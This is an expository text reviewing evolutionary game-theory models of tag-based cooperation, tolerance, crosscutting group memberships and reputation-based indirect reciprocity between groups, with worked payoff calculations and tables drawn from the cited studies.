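In tolerance models, an agent's tag is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a colour, so agents can differ by degrees. Each agent also inherits a second number, its tolerance T, and helps a partner if their tags differ by no more than T. An agent with T = 1 helps everyone, like an unconditional cooperator, and an agent with T close to 0 helps only agents whose tags are nearly the same as its own. Because agents can have different tolerances, one may help another that would not help it.

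Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents of this kind without a grid, starting with random tags and tolerances. A generation runs as follows:

1. Each agent meets three random others and decides whether to help each of them. Helping costs c = 0.1 and gives the partner b = 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with that of one random agent. If the other agent scored higher, its tag and tolerance replace the first agent's.
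3. With probability 10%, an agent's tag changes to a new random number. Also with probability 10%, its tolerance changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tolerance that falls below 0 returns to 0.

Agents have no memory or reputations, so an agent that refuses to help a partner never loses later help as a result. Riolo and colleagues ran the model 30 times at each setting, for 30,000 generations per run.

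### What a zero-tolerance mutant saves

If tags are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with tolerance T helps a random partner with probability 1 − (1 − T)². An agent in the middle of the range accepts tags up to T away on both sides, but an agent near an end accepts fewer. When tolerances are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability is two thirds, which matches the 67% of meetings that led to help at the start of the simulations.

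If everyone has the same tolerance except one mutant with a tolerance of 0, the mutant receives as much help as any agent with its tag would. But it gives none, because no other agent has exactly the same tag.

| Tolerance of the others | Chance of helping a random partner | Acts of help per generation | Points the mutant saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.225 |
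| 1 | 100% | 3 | 0.3 |

The saving is small compared with the 2.25 points an agent receives on average at T = 0.5, but it matters because agents copy whoever scored higher, however small the difference. With three meetings, an agent loses at most 0.3 points by helping, so of two agents, the one that received more help always scores higher. If both received the same amount, the one that gave less scores higher.

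This also explains how the results depend on cost. As long as three acts of help cost less than the benefit of one, the exact cost doesn't affect who wins a comparison. Riolo and colleagues accordingly found that agents helped in about 74% of meetings at every cost from 0.05 to 0.3. At a cost of 0.4, three acts of help cost more than the benefit of one, and the rate fell to 60%. It fell further to 25% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.6.

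### How tolerance widens and collapses

At the standard settings, agents helped in 73.6% of meetings, but their average tolerance was only 0.019. An agent with that tolerance would help fewer than 4% of partners if tags were spread evenly. Agents helped so often because most of them had the same tag.

In a typical run, tolerant agents lose out within a few generations, and by generation 70 the average tolerance has fallen to 0.020 and the rate of helping to 43%. By chance, a few agents with low tolerance have similar tags. They help one another, score well and multiply until their cluster makes up 75% to 80% of the population. Since a tenth of agents get a random new tag in each generation, at most about 81% of meetings can be between two agents that kept the cluster's tag. The rate of helping approaches this ceiling as agents have more meetings, and reaches 79% with ten meetings.

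A dominant cluster then becomes more tolerant, with its average tolerance rising from about 0.010 when it forms to 0.027 at its end. Hardly any agents outside the cluster have similar tags, so its members lose little by being more tolerant. Eventually a mutant appears whose tag lies within the members' tolerance but whose own tolerance is too low to include them. It receives help from most of the population and gives almost none, so its offspring multiply. Because they share its tag, they help one another but not the old cluster. The rate of helping drops sharply until the new cluster has replaced the old one, and then the cycle starts again. In the run that Riolo and colleagues illustrate, this happened at generations 226 and 356.

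Traulsen and Schuster, in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, traced the widening of tolerance to the rule that resets negative tolerances to zero. When they repeated the simulations, 50.0% of tolerance mutations raised an agent's tolerance and only 39.8% lowered it. The rest presumably left it at zero.

A simplified version of the model has only two colours and two tolerances, 0 and 1. Agents with tolerance 0 are ethnocentric and help only their own colour, while agents with tolerance 1 are universal cooperators and help everyone. There are no selfish agents. Ethnocentric agents do better than universal cooperators by c in every meeting with the other colour, and a population without mutation ends up with a single colour.

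In an all-red population, universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents both earn b − c per meeting, so neither has a selective advantage. A blue ethnocentric newcomer receives b from each red universal cooperator and gives nothing, so it can invade once universal cooperators make up more than 1 − c/b of the population, which is 90% at these payoffs. If a small share ε of ethnocentric agents turns into universal cooperators in each step, the share of universal cooperators repeatedly crosses this threshold, and dominance alternates between the two colours.

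A mixture of red and blue universal cooperators can last only if mutation replaces them faster than selection removes them. In a population with equal numbers of both colours, an ethnocentric agent saves c, the cost of helping, in half of its meetings, so with b = 1 the mixture is stable only if c is below 2ε. At ε = 0.01, c would have to be less than 2% of b. Biased mutation therefore produces widespread tolerance in this model, despite selection against it.

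### Agents that may refuse their own tag

An agent with a tolerance of 0 still helps partners whose tags are identical to its own. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, objected that this rule builds cooperation into the model, because once all the agents in a cluster have identical tags, they cannot refuse to help one another. When they repeated the simulations but let tolerance fall to just below zero, where an agent helps nobody, the rate of helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

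In their reply, Riolo and colleagues confirmed this result but attributed it to how often mutation produced agents that never help, or refusers. The rate was high. When an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 mutates in tolerance, it has about a one-in-six chance of ending up below zero, so a cluster of 80 such agents would produce more than one refuser per generation. They reported that cooperation could evolve when mutation favoured refusal less strongly, or when a separate inherited switch controlled whether an agent ever helped. They accepted that refusers can invade any single cluster, but argued that the overall rate of helping depends on how quickly new cooperative clusters replace the ones that fail.

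This argument is sound in principle, and it agrees with the finding, from models of discrete tags, that helpers must acquire new tags faster than free-riders appear. But the reply gave no figures for the rates of helping, and later simulations with an inherited switch for helping found little cooperation. When mutation could turn helping off and on again, agents helped in 1.6% of meetings at the original settings and in fewer than 20% at all the other settings. When mutation could only turn helping off, refusers took over completely, usually within 10 to 20 generations.

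Cooperation survives the change that Roberts and Sherratt made if agents are arranged in a ring and interact only with their two nearest neighbours. In that setting, agents helped in 56% of meetings at the original mutation rate and in 84% at a tenth of that rate. Neighbours on a ring are often copies of the same agent, as on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, so much of the cooperation comes from local structure.

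Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the original model and found further signs that tolerance contributes little to it:

- If agents helped only when the difference between tags was strictly less than T, so that an agent with zero tolerance could refuse its own copies, nobody helped at any cost or number of meetings.
- If each copied tag changed very slightly, the rate of helping with three meetings per generation fell from 74% to between 1.5% and 5.1%, depending on how the model treated agents with equal scores.
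- If every agent's tolerance was fixed at zero, the rate was still about 75%, provided that agents with equal scores sometimes copied each other.

In the version of the model that reproduces the original results, agents with equal scores keep their own traits. Fixing tolerance at zero in this version eliminated helping, probably because no two agents start with the same tag, so nobody helps, all scores are equal and no tag spreads. Tolerance above zero therefore helps the first cluster to form, but identical tags sustain the cooperation afterwards. Edmonds and Hales also found almost no help between agents with different tags. They concluded that the model shows cooperation only when agents must help others with identical tags and groups with the same tag can copy themselves exactly.

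Similarity can support cooperation when it reveals something about behaviour. *Symmetry-based reciprocity* distinguishes tag models by what the tag reveals. If an inherited tag does not itself encode helping, cooperation generally cannot evolve unless the population is structured so that relatives meet. Cooperation can evolve if the cue shows how cooperative the partner is. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports that in two-player games, similarity between the players' decision rules can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing its behaviour alone, but arbitrary tags do not.

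Agents that face defectors may also change their tags instead of their tolerance. *Coevolutionary dynamics of phenotypic diversity and contingent cooperation* (Wu, Wang and Fu, 2017) describes a model in which being able to display several different tags lowers an agent's payoff. The model assumes that cooperators help only agents that display the same tag as they do. Cooperators that can switch to a new tag escape defectors that do not yet display it, so cooperation and a variety of tags evolve together.

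### When refusing a willing partner is costly

Wide tolerance can last if the game penalises refusal. Bruner (2014), in *Diversity, tolerance, and the social contract*, kept numerical tags and tolerances but replaced the donation game with the stag hunt. Two agents who hunt stag together earn S each. An agent who hunts hare earns a smaller amount, H, whatever its partner does, and one who hunts stag alone earns V, the smallest of the three payoffs. Agents hunt stag with partners whose tags differ from theirs by less than T, and hunt hare with everyone else. An agent with a tolerance of 0 always hunts hare, so agents can refuse even partners with identical tags.

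If q is the probability that a partner is willing to hunt stag, hunting stag pays when

q > (H − V)/(S − V).

In one of Bruner's examples, S = 3, H = 2 and V = 0, so q must exceed two thirds. The donation game has no such threshold, because an agent saves c by refusing to cooperate, no matter how willing its partner is.

Bruner started one set of runs with 100 agents that all had the same tag and a tolerance of 0.01. Tolerance could mutate but tags could not, and after 500 generations the average tolerance was 0.624. He attributes the increase to weak selection against mutants with a tolerance of 0, which earn less because they hunt hare among partners willing to cooperate. But when everyone has the same tag, all tolerances above 0 earn the same. A rough calculation suggests that chance mutations of the size he used would raise the average to about 0.5 without any selection, because tolerance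 cannot fall below zero.

Tolerance therefore probably drifts upwards in this model much as it does in the donation game, but a less tolerant mutant fares differently. In the donation game, the mutant accepts help without returning it, and its offspring replace the cluster. In the stag hunt, it earns H with partners with whom it could have earned S, so it does not spread and the wider tolerance remains.

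When tags also mutate, agents gradually spread over the whole range of tags as tolerance increases, and agents at opposite ends come to cooperate with each other. An agent whose tolerance widens much faster than everyone else's does badly because it hunts stag with outsiders who still hunt hare, so universal cooperation has to develop in small steps in this model.

Wide tolerance contributes to this process, since agents with unusual tags survive only if others tolerate them. But the benefit of cooperating with them comes from the stag hunt's payoffs, which can themselves arise from repeated interactions. Bruner cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who showed that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt when agents choose between always refusing and cooperating until the partner first refuses. As with tit-for-tat players, a constant refuser gains from such a partner only once. A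 tolerant agent, like a reciprocator, gains from cooperating with outsiders if refusing them would lose it enough later help.

In the donation game, by contrast, wide tolerance just means cooperating with everyone, so it doesn't explain what would stop less tolerant agents from replacing the tolerant ones.

Even in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on how the population starts and on whether agents can change their tags. Without mutation, all agents ended up hunting stag in every run that began with 0 or 10 unconditional hare hunters among the 100 agents. The same happened in 41% of runs that began with 50 such agents and in 2% of runs that began with 80. In the full model, Bruner also varied the probability that an agent adopts a more successful agent's tag along with its tolerance. When this probability was 40%, the population gathered around one tag and then spread out again in every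 run. This happened in 59% of runs at 15% and in 2% at 5%.

Bruner considers widespread cooperation unlikely under these rules when the trait is one that people can hardly change, such as race. He suggests that agents with both a fixed and a changeable trait might learn to judge each other only by the changeable one, but he did not test whether such agents would do better than agents that judge by the fixed one.

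## Belonging to several overlapping groups

Bruner's suggestion assumes that others can judge an agent by more than one trait. Two agents may then differ on one tag but share another, so each is partly an insider to the other. Sociologists call these memberships crosscutting. The idea goes back at least to a 1920 textbook by Edward Ross, which Mäs, Flache and colleagues (2012) quote in *In the Short Term We Divide, in the Long Term We Unite*. Ross argued that if employers and workers quarrel, Christians and Jews will quarrel less, because each side of the labour dispute includes members of both religions. A society with many crossing divisions "is sewn together by its inner conflicts". But if all the employers are white and all the workers are black, each conflict makes the other worse.

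### Any match or all match

Suppose each tag has four equally common values and an agent's tags are independent. Two strangers differ on a given tag with probability 3/4, and on all n tags with probability (3/4)ⁿ. An agent could help everyone who shares at least one of its tags (the any-match rule) or only those who share all of them (the all-match rule).

| Number of tags | Strangers helped under the any-match rule | Strangers helped under the all-match rule |
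|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 58% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% |

More tags therefore widen help under one rule and narrow it under the other.

The any-match rule widens help only if the tags are at least partly independent. Suppose agents come from four equally large communities, and each of an agent's three tags shows its community with probability 90% and a random value otherwise. Any-match agents then help 35% of all strangers, but only 14% of those from other communities. They would help 58% of strangers if the tags were independent and 25% if the tags always showed the community, the same share as with a single tag. Under the all-match rule, agents help 1.6% of strangers when the tags are independent, 16% when each tag shows the community with probability 90%, and 25% when the tags always show it, but nearly all of the additional help stays within the community.

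Neither rule by itself gives agents a reason to help. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a shared tag is a sign of kinship, and three independent tags would be a more reliable sign than one. If each tag matched between relatives 95% of the time, all-match agents, who help only those sharing all three tags, would still help about 86% of their relatives and hardly any unrelated neighbours. Any-match agents, who help anyone sharing at least one tag, would help nearly all their relatives but also more than half of their unrelated neighbours. By the reasoning that explains why ethnocentric agents do well in this model, additional tags would probably favour the all-match rule.

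### Cooperation in overlapping sets

*Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) works out when helping based on several shared memberships evolves. Each agent belongs to K of M sets, such as workplaces, clubs or neighbourhoods. Two agents play the donation game once for every set they share. Cooperators help only partners who share at least L sets with them, and free-riders never help. Agents then copy the strategy and set memberships of others, more often those with higher payoffs. Occasionally an agent picks a random strategy or random sets instead.

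Cooperation does best when agents switch sets at an intermediate rate. If they hardly ever switch, everyone ends up in the same sets and free-riders can reach every cooperator. If they switch too often, cooperators do not stay together long enough to benefit from one another.

The table gives the lowest benefit-to-cost ratio at which cooperators outnumber free-riders on average, for 100 agents, ten sets and the best rate of switching. The third column gives the chance that two agents with randomly chosen memberships share enough sets for cooperators to help. This chance depends only on K, L and M.

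| Sets per agent (K) | Shared sets required (L) | Random strangers who qualify | Lowest b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 38% | 3.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 71% | 4.29 |
| 3 | 2 | 18% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 3 | 12% | 2.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 99.6% | 7.94 |
| 5 | 3 | 50% | 4.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4% | 1.16 |

When agents join more sets, cooperation needs a much higher benefit if they help anyone who shares one set, and a lower benefit if they help only those who share every set. At the standard ratio of b/c = 3, cooperators who require two shared sets out of three would succeed and would help 18% of random strangers, while those who require only one would fail. Rules between the two extremes can help slightly more strangers than a single membership does, at a slightly lower ratio. Agents with four memberships who require three shared ones help 12% of random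 strangers and need a ratio of 2.09, compared with 10% and 2.17 for agents with one membership.

These figures all assume ten sets. For large populations and L = 1, Tarnita and colleagues' formula for the required ratio depends only on K/M, the fraction of all sets that an agent belongs to. The required ratio is therefore about 2.1 whether agents belong to one of ten sets or ten of a hundred, but the probability that two strangers share a set is 10% in the first case and 67% in the second. Helping more strangers doesn't raise the required ratio in the second case because agents who have copied each other share all ten sets and help each other ten times, which makes up for the help they give strangers. So the any-match rule can spread help widely without a higher benefit, provided that the number of available sets grows along with the number of memberships.

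The same analysis covers other games. Selection favours strategy A over strategy B when

σR + S > T + σP,

where R is what two A players earn, P is what two B players earn, S is what an A player earns against B, and T is what a B player earns against A. The quantity σ measures how strongly the sets bring like agents together, and equals 1 in a fully mixed population. In Bruner's example of the stag hunt, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, stag hunters need a σ above 2. The ratios in the table imply a σ of about 2.7 for one set out of ten, 1.9 for two and 1.3 for five. Belonging to several of a few groups can therefore prevent cooperation even in a game where nobody gains by refusing a willing partner.

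Tarnita and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about the treatment of outsiders than the table may suggest. Agents who share no set never meet, so the model does not test whether they would help complete outsiders. All cooperators in a population also use the same L, so broad and narrow helpers never compete. If they did, narrow helpers would have the same advantage as the less tolerant mutants in Riolo and colleagues' model. The lower thresholds for strict rules are consistent with narrow helpers winning, but do not establish it. Agents can also leave their sets whenever others do better, which people can do with a club but not with a birthplace.

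*Evolution of in-group favoritism*, by Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, adds the missing decision of whether to help outsiders, but each agent belongs to only one group. Agents meet everyone, and each has one probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of helping members of its group and another of helping outsiders. If selection had no effect, both would average one half. On average, the probability of helping outsiders was below one half at every setting, while the probability of helping group members rose above one half when b/c was high enough. This threshold is the same as in Tarnita and colleagues' model when each agent belongs to one set.

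In Fu and colleagues' model, agents became more biased when there were more groups, because they kept helping their own group but helped outsiders less. Fu and colleagues therefore predict that people from communities with a wider range of groups will show stronger favouritism. No agent in the model can belong to two groups, so another group is only another set of outsiders, which may explain why the prediction seems to contradict Ross. They name multiple memberships with competing loyalties as a subject for later work.

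### How crosscutting ties disappear

Agents in both of these models can change groups, so their memberships may not keep overlapping. Two models track how the overlap changes.

*Interindividual cooperation mediated by partisanship complicates Madison's cure for “mischiefs of faction”* (Kawakatsu, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sets with political issues. James Madison had argued that a republic with many different interests would be safe from factions because no faction could act as a single bloc. In the model, each agent cares about K of M issues and takes a liberal or conservative position on each of those K. Two agents play a donation game for every issue they both care about, using the four standard strategies with agreement on that issue in place of a shared tag. An agent may therefore help a neighbour over one issue and refuse the same neighbour over another.

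Every agent also belongs permanently to one of two equally large parties. Party affects whom an agent learns from but does not directly affect whom it helps. An agent always copies a role model from its own party, but the probability that it copies one from the other party falls as partisan bias rises and reaches zero at full bias. Biased agents that take up new issues also tend to adopt their party's position on them.

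At every level of bias, cooperation rose and polarisation fell when more issues were available and when each agent cared about fewer of them. This agrees with Madison and with Tarnita and colleagues' formula, in which a lower K/M makes cooperation easier. But as partisan bias increased, agents' positions on different issues lined up with party and polarisation grew. At extreme bias, cooperation between individuals also rose. Polarisation was worst when agents relied mostly on their peers and seldom explored new issues.

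The rise in cooperation at extreme bias may come from agents helping their own party rather than from more help between parties. Kawakatsu and colleagues measure cooperation as the share of interactions in which an agent helps, and agents interact only over issues they both care about. If members of a party come to care about the same issues and take the same positions, agents who help only like-minded partners will nearly always help members of their own party. If the other party cares about different issues, members of the two parties seldom interact, so their failure to help each other barely lowers the measured share.

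*Inequality, Identity, and Partisanship* (Stewart, Plotkin and McCarty 2021) models agents who choose partners for economic deals and can change their party but not their identity group, such as race or religion. A deal within the group always succeeds and yields 1 unit. A deal with another group requires both partners to be willing and yields 2 units, but it succeeds only 60% of the time, for an average of 1.2. Unlike in the donation game, agents therefore lose expected income by avoiding outsiders. But when the economy is poor, a failed deal hurts an agent close to insolvency so much that the safer partner is the better choice.

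When agents considered only identity group, party had no effect on their dealings, and there was no pressure for party and group to align. When agents considered both, party and group aligned completely in every economic environment. Each party then contained only one group, and no agent had a partner who shared its group but not its party, or its party but not its group.

Parties could continue to include both groups if agents considered only party when choosing whom to deal with. When agents dealt almost entirely within their own party and were not risk-averse, selection favoured parties that included both groups, whose members could make the more valuable deals with the other group without being turned away. Party identity can therefore override group identity and increase dealings between the groups, although agents then avoid the other party instead.

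Stewart and colleagues compared their model with surveys of white Americans at presidential elections from 1964 to 2016. Respondents' preference for white people over others declined, their hostility towards the other party grew, and race came to explain more of the variation in party preference. The model predicts these trends when people start to pay attention to party as well as group. But many other changes in American politics over the same half century could have produced them.

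The economy also affects whether avoidance of outsiders can end. In a good economy, a population is stable if everybody deals with outsiders or if nobody does. In a poor economy, it is stable only if nobody does, and a population that reaches this state stays there after conditions improve. Stewart and colleagues found that redistributing enough wealth through public goods could prevent this, but that a little redistribution could worsen inequality and entrench the division.

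### What models of opinion can show

Mäs and colleagues built a model in which agents persuade each other rather than help each other. They wanted to test the theory that a work team splits into hostile camps if its members' traits line up, an alignment called a faultline. Each simulated team has 20 members with three two-valued traits, and each trait divides the team in half. The strength of the faultline, f, is the correlation between any two traits. At f = 1 the team consists of two groups with no traits in common, while at f = 0.8 three members share traits with both groups.

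Each member's opinion on one issue is the average of four arguments, drawn from ten in favour and ten against. At each step, a random member picks a partner, usually a similar one, adopts one of the partner's arguments and forgets the argument it heard longest ago. A run ends when everyone holds the same arguments, or when two groups with no trait in common hold opposite opinions and no longer talk to each other.

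Every team with f below 1 eventually reached consensus. At f = 1, permanent splits were most common, at 49.6% of runs, when members most strongly preferred similar partners and their traits and opinions closely matched at the start. Permanent splits were rare or absent when that preference was weaker or when traits and opinions were initially unrelated.

Consensus at f below 1 follows from the rules, because two members who share any trait always have some chance of talking, so a split can never be final. The simulations show how long consensus can take. In one run with f = 0.8, the team had split completely after 705 steps, was still almost fully split after 11,750, and agreed only after 46,700. Agreement is slow because members rarely pick partners who are unlike them. If a member with mixed traits shares one trait with someone in the opposite camp, their similarity is a quarter. At the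 strongest preference for similar partners, the member is about a thousand times less likely to pick that person than someone identical to itself.

Once the split had ended, teams with strong faultlines agreed sooner. At the same strong preference, teams with f = 0.8 took about 63,000 steps on average, and teams with f = 0 took about 202,000. With few mixed members, new arguments arrive so rarely that each camp settles on a common view before the next one appears.

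These results do not show that the team members would cooperate. Adopting an argument has no cost, nobody earns a payoff, and there are no free-riders, so the rule r × b > c does not apply. Members who agree about everything could agree to help no one. The model does show that a few mixed members can keep two camps in contact, which is necessary for rewards from outsiders. In models such as Kawakatsu and colleagues', where agents choose whom to help based on agreement, converging opinions would lead agents who help only the like-minded to help more widely. Whether such agents survive, however, depends on costs and benefits that Mäs and colleagues leave out.

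Mäs and colleagues' optimism also depends on the camps continuing to listen to mixed members. They acknowledge that people may come to identify with their camp, ignore arguments typical of the other side, and reject members who fit neither stereotype. They think this would usually delay agreement rather than prevent it, since only complete exclusion stops all influence. But in the run described above, a team that worked together for 10,000 steps would still have been divided at the end.

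Opinions can also become less crosscutting over time. In the model of elections in *How Democracies Polarize* (2022), politicians' positions vary along several dimensions when local politics matters more to voters. As national politics matters more, the same issues decide regional contests everywhere, and politicians gather in two clusters along a single dimension. Like Mäs and colleagues' model, this one describes positions and not whether agents help each other, but it shows another way separate tags can merge into one.

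### How people treat partial insiders

Experiments can test whether people use something like the any-match rule or the all-match rule. *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy* (2026) reports an experiment with "middle groups", which lie between the in-group and the out-group on a scale of identity markers. A die roll determined which group participants were supposed to give to, but they could break the rule in favour of a group they preferred. In interviews afterwards, some said they had followed the die whenever it landed on their own group, but had given to their own group anyway after it landed on the out-group several times in a row.

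Participants treated one middle group neutrally and several others much like the out-group, so sharing some markers was not enough to make someone an insider, and for most middle groups it made little difference. This is closer to the all-match rule, under which additional tags narrow who gets help. However, the experiment measured small acts of favouritism towards people who could not respond, and the markers that defined the in-group and the out-group stayed the same throughout.

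People can also change which of their group memberships counts. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier study that used economic games during the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were strongly biased against each other during the Democratic primary, even though they shared a party. By the general election, when the contest was between parties, the two camps had merged and the bias had disappeared.

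## Reputations that cross group lines

A shared tag tells an agent who its partner is, while a reputation tells it what the partner has done. The tit-for-tat players that spread when agents moved around the grid had to learn this from their own encounters. Under indirect reciprocity, agents learn it from others, so a newcomer from another group can arrive with a good name. The process has five steps:

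1. An agent, the donor, meets a recipient and either helps at cost c or refuses.
2. An observer sees what the donor did.
3. The observer applies a judging rule to decide whether the act was good or bad.
4. The verdict goes into a record, which other agents may share.
5. The donor later needs help from a new partner, who consults the record and helps only if the donor is in good standing.

In the inequality r × b > c, r is now the probability that a refusal becomes known and the next partner acts on it. Every step has to work, so the probabilities multiply. If an observer sees the refusal with probability 90% and always condemns it, the record reaches the next partner with probability 50%, and that partner acts on it with probability 80%, then r is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. At b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3, so 0.36 is barely enough.

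Mistakes lower r, the difference between how often refusers and helpers go without help, because helpers can get bad marks too. Suppose everyone consults the same record, and observers enter the wrong verdict with probability ε. A refuser then gets a bad mark with probability 1 − ε and a helper with probability ε, so r is 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 2%, r is 0.96, and it stays above a third until observers are wrong a third of the time. Occasional mistakes in a common record therefore weaken the incentive to help only slightly. Group lines can weaken it much more, either because the record describes whole groups instead of individuals or because only one group can read it.

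### Rules for judging a refusal

Under image scoring, the simplest judging rule, every act of help is good and every refusal is bad. An agent that follows the record and refuses a known free-rider therefore damages its own reputation. Other rules also depend on the recipient's standing. The four most common ones give the same judgments when that standing is good and differ only when it is bad.

| Judging rule | Helping a good recipient | Refusing a good recipient | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
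|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

In a population without groups, where everyone uses the same record of reputations, the social norms simple standing and stern judging both support full cooperation. Under both norms, an agent can refuse to help a free-rider without damaging its reputation.

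### When outsiders have only a group reputation

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled agents that know the personal reputations of their own group's members but see every other group as a unit with one reputation. Psychologists call this outgroup homogeneity. The population has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, and two partners come from the same group with probability r_in.

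Agents in this model make three kinds of judgement. An agent's own group judges how it treats insiders and, separately, how it treats outsiders. Other groups judge how it treats outsiders and apply that judgement to its whole group. A rule labels each of the four cases in the table good or bad, so each kind of judgement can follow any of 16 rules. Masuda combined the resulting 4,096 sets of rules with 16 ways of behaving and checked whether agents that behaved differently could invade each combination.

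If mirror images are counted as one, 270 combinations sustained full cooperation within groups and also withstood whole groups of mutants that followed the same judging rules.

| Help for outsiders | Own group's rule for its members' treatment of outsiders | Other groups' rule | Stable combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | simple standing, stern judging or shunning | simple standing or stern judging | 18 |
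| Half the time | simple standing or stern judging | image scoring or shunning | 12 |
| Never | a rule that approves of refusing outsiders | any rule, if the own group's rule fits it | 240 |

Masuda counted how many sets of rules would preserve each state once a population was in it. He did not simulate how populations arrive at these states, so we cannot conclude from the counts that favouritism is more likely than full cooperation. In a harsher test, where mutant groups could bring their own judging rules, full cooperation survived in eight combinations, all of which used only simple standing and stern judging.

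The middle row of the table results from bad reputations spreading between groups. Under image scoring or shunning, a group gets a bad reputation when its members refuse to help a group in bad standing. One mistaken judgment can therefore spread from group to group, and in the long run half the groups are in bad standing at any time. At b = 3, c = 1 and r_in = 0.5, an agent earns 2 points a round under full cooperation, 1.5 if agents help outsiders half the time, and 1 if they never help outsiders.

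All of these combinations require

b × r_in > c.

In an infinitely large group, one agent's conduct has no effect on the group's reputation, so outsiders treat an agent the same way whether or not it helps them. Only members of its own group track its individual conduct. It meets them with probability r_in, which takes the place of r. At b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation requires more than a third of meetings to be within the group.

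Help for outsiders in this model depends on insiders withholding help from a member that has wronged an outsider. More contact between groups weakens this incentive, because an agent less often meets someone who knows what it did. Gross and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where outsiders can see an individual's contributions and reward them. Whether contact helps therefore depends partly on who knows how an individual has behaved.

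Masuda also examined agents that judge consistently. If all three judgements follow the same rule, full cooperation is the only stable outcome in which agents help their own group, and it requires simple standing or stern judging. Partial consistency does not guarantee full cooperation. If a group judges its members' treatment of insiders and outsiders by one rule, total refusal to help outsiders is unstable, but agents can still settle on helping them only half the time. If an agent's own group and other groups judge dealings with outsiders by the same rule, total refusal remains stable when that rule rates refusal as good.

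No set of rules in the search supported both full cooperation and favouritism. Masuda infers that advising individuals to help outsiders will not work unless the rules for judging others also change, since an agent that took the advice would do worse than its neighbours. The inference assumes that everyone in the population follows the same rules, which is a strong assumption for groups that have little contact with one another.

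### One refusal under two kinds of record

This example shows how a group record affects the incentive to help. Ten red agents interact with blue agents, with b = 3 and c = 1. Nine of them help every blue agent in good standing, while the tenth refuses one and saves 1 point. Each red agent then meets a new blue partner, who consults a record and refuses anyone in bad standing.

When both groups share an accurate record of each individual, the refuser gets a bad mark and loses 3 points of help, while the other nine lose nothing. The refuser is 2 points worse off than if it had helped.

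The example's group record uses the method from *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024). An observer watches one randomly chosen member of a group, judges what it did and applies that judgment to everyone in the group. One time in ten, the observer picks the refuser, and none of the ten red agents gets help. Otherwise the observer picks a helper, and all ten get help, including the refuser.

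| | Individual record | Group record |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser's expected loss of help | 3 | 0.3 |
| Refuser's gain or loss after saving 1 point | −2 | +0.7 |
| Expected loss of the nine helpers together | 0 | 2.7 |

The expected loss of help is 3 points under both records, but the group record shifts nine tenths of it onto agents that did nothing wrong. In a group of n, r falls to 1/n, so refusing is unprofitable only if b/n exceeds c. At b = 3 and c = 1, a group record can deter refusal in a group of two, but in a group of three the refuser breaks even.

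The group record also harms blue agents in a way the table doesn't show. When the red group is judged bad, blue agents refuse to help nine reliable partners, who then have a reason to stop helping blue agents.

### The price of knowing individuals

Agents may still use group records because individual ones take more effort to keep. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, the population is split into two groups of equal size, and everyone meets everyone. Some agents always help and others never do. The rest are discriminators, which help partners in good standing. A discriminator checks the partner's group record with probability p and the partner's individual record otherwise. Each check of an individual record takes η points off its payoff, while checking a group record takes nothing off. The main results use stern judging, b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% error rate in both acting and judging.

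The groups are infinitely large, so an agent's conduct affects only its individual record. Apart from errors and the cost of looking, r is therefore about 1 − p, and cooperation needs

(1 − p) × b > c,

or p below two thirds. This rough calculation fits what Kawakatsu and colleagues found when all records were public. Discriminators that used only individual records could hold out against free-riders from a wide range of starting mixtures. The range shrank as p rose, and at p = 0.67 and p = 1 universal refusal was the only stable outcome.

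A population in which every agent uses group records can be highly cooperative as long as no free-rider appears. A high rate of cooperation there is therefore not evidence that it is secure against free-riders.

Cooperation also requires that discriminators give up little payoff to use individual records. When discriminators used only individual records and competed with unconditional helpers and free-riders, cooperation survived when this loss, η, was 0.2 but collapsed when it was 0.3, less than a third of what a helper gives up in one act of help. The loss has to be small because nearly everyone in a cooperative population is in good standing, so looking up a partner seldom changes what a discriminator does. The model's error rates imply that a discriminator among other discriminators earns only about 0.14 points more per meeting than an unconditional helper, before subtracting η. At higher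 η, unconditional helpers start to spread, and free-riders can then exploit them.

Discriminators that use group records avoid the payoff loss from using individual ones, but switching can leave the population open to invasion by free-riders. Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled competition among free-riders, discriminators that used only group records and discriminators that used only individual records. When using individual records reduced payoffs enough, group-record discriminators replaced individual-record discriminators and were then replaced by free-riders, which could not have invaded the original population directly. The outcome was much the same when ethnocentric agents took the place of free-riders, and when the payoff loss was large, ethnocentrism was the only stable state.

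Group records also leave fewer chances for error, because an observer judges one member on behalf of the whole group instead of judging every member separately. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that agents relied more on group records when errors were common, when helping brought smaller benefits and when individual records carried a larger payoff penalty.

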